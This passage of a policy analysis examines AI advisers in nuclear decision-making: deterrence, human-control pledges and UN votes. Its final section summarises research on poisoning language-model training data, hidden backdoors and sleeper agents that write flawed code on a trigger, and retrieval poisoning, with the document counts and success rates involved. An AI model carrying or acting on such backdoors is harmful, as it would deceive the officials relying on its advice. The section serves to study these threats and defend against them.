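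A state with a large enough lead in AI might overcome deception by making interceptors and sensors more cheaply. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of stopping it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker, and missile defence is unsustainable. Pimpale expects that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. If an interceptor cost $100,000, the leading state could outspend a rival that still paid $1 million for each missile. It could also afford enough radar satellites to follow mobile launchers and, in some conditions, the wakes of submarines. Pimpale's comparison leaves out decoys, which are much cheaper than launchers.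 He says the weaker state could poison the leader's data or sabotage its training runs if it acted before the gap became too wide.

Geist's argument is less reassuring about the weaker state's own AI advisers. The weaker state is hiding when its rival looks for its launchers, but it is searching when it tries to tell whether the rival is preparing to attack. Its analysts then have to work from incomplete and possibly false data. The reasoning that suggests its forces are hard to find also implies that its leaders could be badly misinformed. Geist and Blumenthal expected a "more jittery world" for a related reason. A state that knows it cannot see what its enemy is hiding will feel insecure even when the enemy is hiding nothing, and efforts to build trust will suffer because either side could be staging a deception.

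### Retaliation without the adviser

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours that there are three ways to defeat a state's second-strike capability:

- Destroying the whole arsenal in a "splendid first strike", which means locating every submarine and mobile launcher as well as the silos.
- Disabling NC3, so that leaders cannot decide on retaliation or get the order through.
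- Building missile defences strong enough to stop whatever the victim launches.

They consider all three extremely difficult, even with much better AI. Radar is little use under water, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one would have gained very little. Mobile launchers can hide in tunnels, under netting or among decoys. The United States is discussing a missile defence system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years. It might stop North Korea's missiles, but certainly not Russia's. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems include bunkers 700 metres underground and separate networks that use different frequencies and software.

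Corrupted advice could help an attacker with the first two routes, but it would not be enough for either. A false intelligence summary might persuade leaders that they were safe, so that they left launchers in garrison and submarines in port, but it would not reveal the location of a submarine already at sea. Contradictory warnings could delay an order, but a late order can still reach the forces that survive. Britain has prepared for the loss of its government by giving each of its missile submarines a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. An AI adviser in London would have no part in the commander's decision.

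The attacker would also have to trust its own AI advisers. Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling the President that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. A President would probably wonder whether China had fooled the system, and no one could test the system in advance.

How much protection this gives depends partly on how a state operates its forces in peacetime. Pimpale notes that countries with mobile launchers can disperse them when tension is high. False reassurance would do more harm to a state that waits for a warning before dispersing its launchers than to one that always keeps submarines at sea.

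The value of this opening also depends on how much success an attacker would want. Many academics think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. US policy has long favored damage limitation instead, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. An attacker who thought this way would value corrupted advice that kept a few more launchers in their garrisons, even if it could not prevent all retaliation.

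Pimpale raises the more direct possibility that AI tools for finding software flaws could help an attacker confuse a rival's warning system, delay it or make people doubt it. He thinks the attacker probably couldn't hack the system outright. Many nuclear states plan to launch on warning, before enemy warheads land, and he counts suppressing that launch among the requirements for a disarming strike. Missiles fired from submarines on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, so even a short delay might be enough to prevent a launch on warning.

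Even a secure second strike cannot deter an attacker who wrongly believes a deception has worked, and it does not stop a leader from launching in response to a false alarm. Winter-Levy thinks there could be periods when AI improves faster than states can adapt. A rival might not notice such a period beginning, because better software for processing intelligence requires no visible construction. He still expects political caution and the need for testing to slow the state with the advantage.

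Goldstein and Salib base their doubts about a disarming strike partly on the age of nuclear weapons technology. The first nuclear weapons contained no computers, so they had no software for an enemy to corrupt. Engineers of the 1950s would recognise the technology that a long-range missile needs. They describe submarines as small metal tubes scattered across a vast ocean.

Goldstein and Salib also expect threatened states to adapt. Only the President can order an American nuclear launch, so killing the President could briefly leave the country unable to respond. If drones made assassination easier, the United States could give launch authority to more people. Other states might automate retaliation, or threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile in place, relying on the threat of climate damage to deter attackers. Goldstein and Salib call such measures extraordinarily dangerous because they raise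 the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

Both points have limits when applied to advice. The person who decides whether to launch even a simple weapon may have read an AI-written summary. Spreading launch authority would also create more decision-makers whom false information could mislead. A deception that might fail in a conference of senior officers could succeed with a lone commander cut off from the capital.

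### States choose how far to rely on AI

Governments can limit what an attacker can exploit by limiting how much they rely on AI. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that the more confident a state is in its second-strike forces, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. A state whose submarines will survive an attack gains little from a warning system that saves a minute but sometimes fails, while a state that fears losing everything in the first strike may think the minute is worth the risk.

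Horowitz gives other reasons to expect restraint. Armed forces want equipment that works, and the difficulty of fully testing AI is already a major obstacle to its use in critical American systems. Leaders also dislike giving up control over escalation. He thinks many predictions of disaster assume that governments will act against these obvious interests.

Horowitz expects trust in any particular use of AI to go through three periods. At first, enthusiasm exceeds performance and people rely on the technology too much. Disappointment then makes them trust it too little, even as it improves. Experience eventually brings their expectations into line with what the technology can do. The greatest danger comes if a military adopts a tool during the first period, while it still has serious faults. Horowitz says there is not yet enough evidence to test any of this in nuclear forces.

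Horowitz's argument is least reassuring about the countries most at risk. He names North Korea and Pakistan as states that may be more tempted by automation because they feel vulnerable. He adds that autocrats who distrust their own soldiers may welcome machines that reduce the number of people between them and the weapons. The states with the most reason to rely on AI may also be the likeliest targets of deception, because an attacker has more hope of disarming a state that is unsure of its deterrent, and a false report could do more damage there.

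This connection makes it more likely that the threatened state will rely heavily on AI advice in the same crisis in which a rival is ready to corrupt that advice. Suppose each condition holds in one crisis out of five. They would coincide in one crisis out of 25 if they were unrelated, but could coincide in as many as one out of five if the same weakness caused both. The figures are invented, but they show why low average reliance among nuclear states would not prove that the danger was low.

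The connection may be weaker than this. A frightened state can build decoys, disperse its launchers or give commanders more authority without using AI. A poor or isolated country may also have few digital systems for an attacker to reach. And Horowitz's argument gives confident states a reason to avoid AI in plainly dangerous uses, such as automated warning, but no particular reason to avoid it in intelligence summaries and staff work, where the Pentagon is already adopting it.

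Confidence can also change quickly. Horowitz accepts that surveillance would threaten second-strike forces more if AI progressed faster than experts expect. He cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected it to take about 45 years for machines to be able to do mathematical research. By June 2026, Pimpale could point to mathematical discoveries by OpenAI's systems. If governments come to fear for their weapons, Pimpale expects them to shorten their decision times and rely more on launch on warning, possibly before any rival can disarm them.

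### Which uses are worth the risk

Lin, who reviewed Geist's book, has also proposed a way for governments to make the choice. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, rejects a single verdict on AI in the nuclear field, because its uses range from word processing to advice on war. He judges a use less risky the more of these conditions it meets:

- Mistakes would have minor consequences.
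- Businesses are developing something similar, so there is experience to draw on.
- People have enough time to review the output.
- They can check the output against a clear, known truth.
- The rest of the system can keep working without the AI.
- Some independent means exists to limit the damage if the AI fails.

Predicting when missile parts will wear out fits these conditions well, but advising during a nuclear crisis fits them badly. The consequences could be catastrophic, there may be only minutes for review, and nobody can look up an opponent's true intentions. Lin himself considers AI poorly suited to judging intent and better at optimisation than at recommending courses of action. An AI adviser could still meet the fifth condition if officers kept direct sensor feeds and enough trained analysts to work without it.

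One of Lin's examples depends on the loss of an outside check. In November 1979 someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, which then displayed a false attack. Lin thinks an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real, since a realistic tape contains the data that a real attack would produce. That would be true if the AI's only source were the contaminated computer. An AI with separate access to the satellites and radars might have noticed that they were detecting nothing, as officers did when a chip failed in 1980.

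Lin also thinks the risk depends on which weapons the state using the adviser has. A false warning is most dangerous to a state that might launch its silo-based missiles before they are hit. If that state got rid of those missiles, the same warning would create less pressure to act. Lin does not say whether the United States should get rid of its silo-based missiles.

Lin's conditions deal mainly with a state's own mistakes. In *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a talk to the Pugwash scientists' group, Lin (2025) concentrates on operational risk and lists an adversary's use of AI to expose decision-makers to disinformation as a separate subject. Deliberate attack makes some of his conditions harder to meet. For instance, commercial experience is a poor guide to how a tool will perform once a hostile government has studied it.

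### The cost of refusing good advice

People also make mistakes without AI. Horowitz points out that tired, angry or badly trained people have caused many deaths in war, and that software might do some of their work better. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) makes a case that AI could lower nuclear risk through better early warning and more resilient second-strike forces. If a President has ten minutes to decide, software that recognised a launch two minutes sooner would give the President twelve. Horowitz thinks the extra time could allow more careful thought and reduce the pressure to act on a false warning.

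The best-known false alarm can support either side of this argument. In 1983 a Soviet warning system signaled an American missile attack, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a malfunction. Horowitz uses the case to show the danger of trusting machines. But the system did not use machine learning, and a better one might not have raised the false alarm that Petrov had to judge.

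AI could also help before a crisis begins. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants the Pentagon to use large language models to study how conflicts might escalate, while keeping people involved in launch decisions. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* similarly argues that AI is mainly valuable for helping people think about escalation, risk and bargaining. Planners would have time to question the results, so this use meets Lin's third condition. A corrupted study could still do harm if its conclusions were built into war plans that leaders later used in a hurry.

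Horowitz also warns that too much distrust can do harm. In the American Civil War, Union generals were slow to adopt repeating rifles that already worked well, and their army probably fought worse as a result. A warning officer who ignores a reliable system may miss evidence that an alarm is false. But Horowitz allows that a little too much doubt could be useful in missile warning, because it guards against too much trust.

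Whether the benefit is worth the exposure depends on how often an attacker would succeed. Suppose that leaders without AI would make a disastrous mistake in four crises out of 100, and that a good adviser would reduce this to one. If a corrupted adviser always led to disaster, an attacker would cancel the gain by corrupting it in just over three crises out of 100. Nobody knows the real numbers. Tests for ordinary errors can help estimate the benefit, but not how often an attacker would succeed, because an attacker would choose the moment and type of failure.

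An AI that could question alarms but never raise them would reduce the chance of a war caused by a software error. It would also help an attacker who wanted to pass off a real attack as harmless. Software that could only raise alarms would avoid this problem, but an outsider who wanted to start a war could use it to cause a false alarm.

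## The promises of human control and the case for them

Nuclear-armed states have responded to worries about AI mainly by promising that people, not machines, will decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain, France and China have all made this promise. Some of the texts deal only with the final decision, while others also cover the information a leader receives beforehand, to which an AI adviser contributes.

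### The Western statements of 2022

In its June 2022 AI strategy, Britain's Ministry of Defence promised to ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", regardless of how Britain used AI in its strategic systems. This promise keeps a politician in charge of the weapons but does not mention the advice that politician receives.

The next month Britain, France and the United States made a broader promise in a joint paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They would keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use. In October the United States similarly promised in its *Nuclear Posture Review*, a public statement of nuclear policy, to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the President's decisions to begin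 or end the use of nuclear weapons. A human is in the loop when a process cannot go forward until that person acts.

"Executing" refers to the steps after a leader decides, such as checking and sending the order, and "informing" refers to the steps before. The NORAD commander's validation of a missile warning clearly informs a decision, and a briefing on an enemy's intentions could too. Because the American text includes decisions to end nuclear use, it would also apply to reports on whether an enemy had stopped firing.

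The three governments did not define "critical". It must mean that people act at certain points rather than at every step, because computers already pick out launches from satellite data before any officer sees them. Under the statements, each government can choose which points those are. An analyst who reads and forwards an AI-written summary might satisfy the promise, or the summary might not count as critical.

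### American rules and legislation

On 24 October 2024, the Biden administration instructed its own officials to follow this policy. Its *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* barred agencies from certain uses of AI, including removing the human in the loop for actions "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

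This rule is stronger than a policy statement because an official who broke it would be disobeying an order. But the President can change it without asking Congress or any foreign government. It also bars agencies from removing the person but not from using AI, so software could draft a warning assessment or rank the options as long as someone still had to act on the result.

Congress has been more cautious. In April 2023, Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck proposed the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. Congress did not pass the bill, which would have denied federal money for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

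In December 2024 Congress put a statement of policy into the annual defence act for fiscal year 2025. Under section 1638, the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checking of messages from commanders and the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the President's decisions. A later President cannot repeal the section without Congress, but it sets no penalty, and it covers the weapons and the orders that reach them. A false intelligence summary could mislead the President without affecting any of the safeguards it names.

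### The Biden–Xi statement

In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, publicly urged China and Russia to make the same promise. Two months later China suspended its arms control talks with the United States to protest American weapons sales to Taiwan.

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House account. The sentence does not mention AI, but it comes between one on AI safety and another in which the leaders called for prudence in developing military AI.

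The two leaders promised less than the three Western governments had in 2022. Their statement covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the actions that inform it. Either country could therefore use AI to interpret warning data or prepare advice for its leaders without contradicting the statement. The leaders also affirmed only a need for human control, which is weaker than accepting an obligation to maintain it. They did not define human control or set up a way to check each other's systems. They signed no treaty, so either country's next leader could abandon the position without breaking international law.

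### The General Assembly vote

A year later, on 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems until the world eliminates nuclear weapons.

The Assembly also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that NC3 systems containing AI will remain under human control and will not start a decision on nuclear use on their own. It said they should tell other governments how they put this into practice, but only voluntarily and without harming their national security.

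The Assembly's preamble comes closer to the problem of corrupted advice than any of the other texts do. In it, the Assembly expressed concern about "induced distortions in decision-making environments" and about AI's potential for "malfunction, exploitation or intrusion". It also warned that misleading output could lead to the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. These passages explain why the Assembly acted but do not require states to defend their AI advisers against an enemy.

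None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists six of them (North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States) as voting against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other three, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

Their reasons differed, as Mennesson and Harjani (2026) explain in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Britain, France and the United States objected that the text did not reflect the benefits AI might bring to NC3. China abstained, but for a similar reason. Pakistan thought the text overlooked risks outside NC3 and differences in how nuclear states manage their systems and what they disclose about them.

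Russia called it premature for the Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear-weapon states had done so among themselves. This objection to the forum and timing left open whether Russia would accept a promise negotiated by the nuclear powers. Russian military writers had also insisted on keeping humans in the loop. But Russia has not joined either the Western statement of 2022 or the Biden–Xi statement.

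Britain and France objected to this particular nuclear text, which went further on their command systems than they had offered to go, rather than to any UN text on military AI. On the same day, the Assembly adopted a general resolution on AI in the military domain by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States and Russia opposed that one too, but Britain, France and China neither opposed it nor abstained.

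The resolution is not legally binding, but Mennesson and Harjani think it created some expectations about responsible conduct. They read the opposition of four of the five officially recognised nuclear powers as a sign that those governments wanted to guard against such expectations. That is plausible, though a government may also vote against a text because it thinks it is wrong.

The Assembly put the subject on the agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026. Such resolutions go first to the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and then to the full Assembly. The final vote in 2025 came in December, so on the usual timetable a successor resolution would come to a vote around the end of 2026.

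### The Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at two meetings in the autumn of 2026. Both governments issued written results from the first, Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible.

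The American version was almost identical. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com staff article, quotes both governments, and the main difference is that the White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Neither government defined an AI incident. A fault in an AI adviser that made one country look as if it were attacking would seem to qualify, but a government might be reluctant to admit to a rival that its warning or intelligence software was failing.

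China's list of results does not mention human control of nuclear weapons. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported that Xi spoke in his opening remarks in Washington of keeping the development of AI "always under human control", but he was referring to AI in general.

The second meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. Bessent also said the agreement meant that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Both quotations are from a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

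The first description covers any military decision, which could include the choice of a single target, while the second covers only major operations. A nuclear strike would fall under either, although Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", because a person who presses a button on a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision but may not control it.

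On the same day, Trump made a different claim at a White House press conference, saying that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to *Trump Says He and President Xi Agreed on Joint AI Safety Measures* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Such rules could cover military AI, but his quoted remarks do not mention it.

The Chinese account does not confirm Bessent's version. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urges both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's own advice rather than an agreement between the two presidents. The agreement it reports is to prepare an action plan for a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability".

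The longer Chinese text, Yang and Wang's *Xi Jinping Meets US President Trump* (2026), adds that Trump proposed more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence, but it contains no agreement on military AI either. The presidents may have reached an oral understanding that Beijing chose not to publicise, or Bessent may have described a general exchange as an agreement. The two governments had published matching wording in September, but the public evidence for the November claim about military decisions is Bessent's account. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

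Vladimir Putin was also in China, and Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reported that the three leaders reached agreements on energy and "nuclear risks". That description does not mention AI, so it is not evidence that Russia has now promised human control. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

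### How the texts compare

In the table, "information" means the warnings, intelligence and advice behind a decision on nuclear use.

| Text | Covers the decision? | Covers the information? | Covers all of NC3? | Binding? | Verifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British statement, June 2022 | Yes | No | No | Political promise | No |
| British, French and US paper, July 2022, and US posture review, October 2022 | Yes | "Critical" actions only | No | Political promise | No |
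| US framework, October 2024 | Yes | "Critical" actions only | No | On US agencies, unless a President changes it | Not by other states |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Yes | No | No | Political promise | No |
| US defence act for 2025, section 1638 | Only its execution | No | In part | US law, but a policy without penalties | Not by other states |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Yes | Where NC3 systems supply it | Yes | No | No; reports are voluntary |
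| Trump–Xi agreement, November 2026, as Bessent described it | As a military decision | No | No | No published text | No |

The General Assembly's text is the broadest in the table, but the Western wording of 2022 may go further in one respect. The Assembly's demand applies to NC3 systems, so it does not cover an intelligence tool outside NC3, even if the tool's summary reaches a president. The three governments referred instead to critical actions, which could include preparing that summary on any computer, though this reading would help only if a government adopted it.

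Verification would be difficult even if states wanted it. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a state has, but not whether software or an officer approved a warning. An inspector would need access to some of the most secret computers a state owns, and engineers could change the software after the inspector left.

### The case for the promise

Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the Lima statement was an important one about AI and nuclear doctrine, and that it showed two competitors could still manage a serious risk responsibly. The defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp have also urged nuclear-armed states to commit to human control. Critics reply that such a promise may move the exposure from the launch decision to the advice behind it, but supporters can accept that and still consider the promise worth making.

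The most direct benefit of promising human control is that it rules out a launch no human has decided on. A machine with authority to retaliate would have to correctly judge every doubtful signal like those American duty officers conferred about in 1979. People can also be wrong, but they can telephone another command post, notice that a report makes no political sense, or wait. If a state keeps its promise, a software fault can start a nuclear war only if it also misleads a person.

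This benefit may become more valuable as AI improves. Goldstein and Salib expected that states afraid of losing their leaders or weapons might automate retaliation, and a government that has publicly rejected the idea is more likely to resist it. The possibility is not remote, since North Korea's nuclear forces law of September 2022 provides for an "automatic" strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system. The law does not specify whether a machine or an officer with advance orders would launch the weapons.

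The states that made the promise also gave up little, because most of them already had the reasons for restraint that Horowitz described. They can still use AI for maintenance, planning and warning. This freedom seems to matter a lot to them, since Britain, France and the United States objected in the vote on resolution 80/23 that the text neglected AI's benefits for NC3.

A promise of human control that is easy to make may change little, because states tend to promise what they already intend to do. The countries most tempted to automate would also find the promise hard to make. North Korea voted against resolution 80/23 and Pakistan abstained. For the United States and China, the promise is better understood as a safeguard against a later change of mind than as a restriction on current plans.

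States give up little by promising human control, which makes the lack of verification less damaging. A state that secretly exceeds a limit on missiles gains weapons its rival doesn't have, whereas a state that secretly lets a machine launch them mainly adds to its own risk of an accidental war. Automatic retaliation also deters only rivals who know about it, so a state that builds such a system for deterrence has a reason to reveal it. This reasoning is not perfectly reliable, since the Soviet Union kept its partly automated Perimetr system secret for years.

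Supporters also hope that repetition will turn the promise into a norm, a shared expectation that states follow without a treaty. Three Western powers made the promise in 2022, China accepted a narrower version in 2024, and in 2025 the General Assembly noted both and urged other states to make similar declarations. A government that gave a machine authority to launch would now have to explain itself to allies and rivals who could quote these texts. The norm is firmest for the launch decision, on which the American, British, French and Chinese positions agree. It is much weaker for the information behind that decision, which China has not promised to keep under human control.

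The last part of the case is that a small agreement can make larger ones easier. In Lima, Washington and Beijing agreed on a nuclear question only four months after China had suspended their arms control talks. In 2026 they agreed on the AI dialogue and the incident channel. This sequence does not prove that the Lima agreement led to the later ones, because the countries had held talks on AI before Lima. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that analysts saw no major breakthrough in September but valued the working groups, which could help keep disputes from escalating. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, was more doubtful. She told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in their competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

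Such talks could deal with corrupted advice more directly than the promises do. Washington and Beijing could agree that a false warning caused by AI counts as an incident, and decide who would call whom and how quickly. Each could also explain which actions it considers critical to informing a nuclear decision. Neither step would require inspectors or disclosing any software. Mennesson and Harjani list the meaning of human control and oversight among the questions governments still have to answer.

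## Whether an adversary could reach and corrupt the advice

Before an AI adviser is installed, an attacker can poison its training data or tamper with the model itself. Once the adviser is in use, the attacker can plant false documents in the sources it searches or feed misleading signals to the sensors that supply its data. Some of these attacks require only a website that anyone can edit, while others require access inside an AI company. Nobody has published a test of any of them on a nuclear adviser, so the evidence comes from laboratory models, commercial chatbots and a few past intrusions.

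### Poisoned training data

Developers build a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, mostly from the public web. In post-training, developers use a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions. An outsider who wants to poison pretraining needs only a way to publish text that the developer will later collect.

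Researchers used to assume that the attacker would have to control a fixed share of the training text. That would protect the largest models, because even 0.1 per cent of their training text is a huge amount of writing. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numerical values that a model adjusts as it learns), on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

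The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text, each meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase. They saw no successful backdoor with 100 documents, but 250 worked at every model size. They measured success by how much the unpredictability of the model's writing rose after the trigger. A rise of 50 on their scale meant noticeable damage, and 250 documents produced a rise of more than 200. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

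The same pattern appeared in post-training. Souly and colleagues trained an existing model with 8 billion parameters to answer harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples they needed. If a defence ministry adapts a commercial model with its own data, a single dishonest contractor could supply enough poisoned examples to corrupt it.

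The study has limits. Anthropic described the attacks as "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Gibberish might make a leader distrust an AI adviser, but it could not persuade anyone that an attack was harmless. A model with 13 billion parameters is also small compared with the leading commercial systems. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive realistic post-training, though they found in a separate experiment that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

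Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives later training on clean data. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1 per cent of it poisoned, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. They counted an attack as successful if the agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. When the trigger was text that might occur naturally in the victim's own files, the attack succeeded on 13 per cent of test requests with the smallest model, 52 per cent with the middle one and 93 per cent with the largest, which had 4 billion parameters. With a rare trigger that the attacker would have to place in front of the agent, the attack succeeded on only 10.5 per cent, even with the largest model.

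Clean post-training therefore does not reliably remove a backdoor, and larger models may be more vulnerable. But this attack poisoned 0.1 per cent of the training data, or 100 million tokens, compared with 250 documents, or about 420,000 tokens, in the earlier study. Hu and colleagues still recorded some successes with about 500,000 tokens, though an occasional success is of little use to an attacker who needs the backdoor to work in one particular crisis. Nobody has settled whether a complex backdoor in the largest models needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the data. A fixed number would make the attack much easier. At a fixed share of 0.1 per cent, poisoning the roughly 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train its Llama 3 models would take 15 billion tokens, more text than all of English Wikipedia.

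Another experiment came closer to the slanted judgement an attacker might want in an intelligence summary. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an attempt to make models favour one named entity over another by adding false contributions to public discussions. With 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data poisoned, the smallest model's preference for the attacker's choice rose from 55 to 74 per cent. Ordinary instruction training then removed much of the shift, especially in larger models. The two largest, with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, kept less than 15 per cent of it, compared with about 40 per cent in the smallest.

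These models were far smaller than commercial ones, so the trend may not continue in larger models. If it does, propaganda alone will be a poor way to slant a large model's judgement, and an attacker would do better with a backdoor. The attacker would then have to guess, perhaps years ahead, what words or files the AI adviser would encounter in a crisis.

The owner of a poisoned model would probably notice nothing before the trigger appeared. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5 per cent on general tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for a clean one. Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06 per cent of samples. Developers can screen training text, record where it came from, continue training on clean data and search finished models for hidden triggers. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute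 for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) considers these defences weak. Filters miss poisoned examples that look valid, thorough audits are expensive, and methods for repairing a poisoned model are immature. Hershkovitz advises governments to assume that some poisoning will happen and prepare to work under that uncertainty.

The memorandum's summary calls data poisoning practical and no longer hypothetical. Its later discussion of language models is more cautious and describes attacks on their training as "largely theoretical" in systems now in use. The cautious judgement fits the public evidence better, since researchers planted all the backdoors described above in their own models.

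### A compromised model or supplier

An attacker inside the company that makes a model could choose the training examples or alter the finished model directly, rather than hoping that the right web pages end up in the training data. This access is much harder to get, unless the company is under the attacker's influence.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a dishonest supplier who trains a classifier can give it a backdoor that no practical amount of testing will find, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. For some simple kinds of model, the backdoor stays hidden even from an inspector who can read every parameter. The researchers did not prove this stronger result for large language models.

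Safety training may not help either. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, which persisted most strongly in the largest models. Training a model to behave well on prompts that had provoked the bad behaviour taught it to recognise its trigger more precisely.

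A possible commercial example emerged in October 2026, when Arghire (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for an American organisation than for a Chinese one. Code for a US defence contractor's application was 19 per cent more likely to be hackable. This could be the result of a deliberate backdoor. It could also be accidental, because a model can learn different patterns from the text it associates with different countries.

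Qwen3-Coder is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation of such models from China. They warned that people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from. They also found that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

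The companies in the investigation were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. This is evidence that Chinese models spread easily through American business, but it doesn't show that one has reached a military AI adviser. A defence contractor could still buy a document-summarising tool without knowing which model it uses. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the committees recommended a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and an "AI bill of materials", which would list a product's AI components.

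Those measures would do little to stop a spy or hacker at an American supplier. In 2020 investigators discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, a trusted software supplier. The hackers used the code to break into nine federal agencies, and the US government later attributed the operation to Russian intelligence.

Open weights also help an attacker that had no part in making a model. If the attacker learns which model its rival uses, it can practise on an exact copy instead of an imperfect stand-in.

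A buyer can check a digital signature to confirm that nobody altered a model after the supplier approved it, but the signature doesn't protect against the supplier. Comparing answers from two companies' models is more useful because an attacker would have to compromise both, but both companies may have collected the same poisoned web pages.

### False documents that a model retrieves

Many AI tools search a database or the web and base their answers on what they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who wants to mislead such a tool only has to put a document where it will search. The attacker can also wait until a crisis begins and write a document that fits it, so they don't need to predict the crisis years in advance.

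In the 2024 study *PoisonedRAG*, Zou and colleagues added five false texts per target question to a collection of millions, and a model drawing on that collection gave their chosen answer about 90 per cent of the time. They knew the questions in advance, and the questions had short factual answers. An intelligence analyst's request would be harder to predict, and a judgement about an opponent's intentions would normally draw on many more documents.

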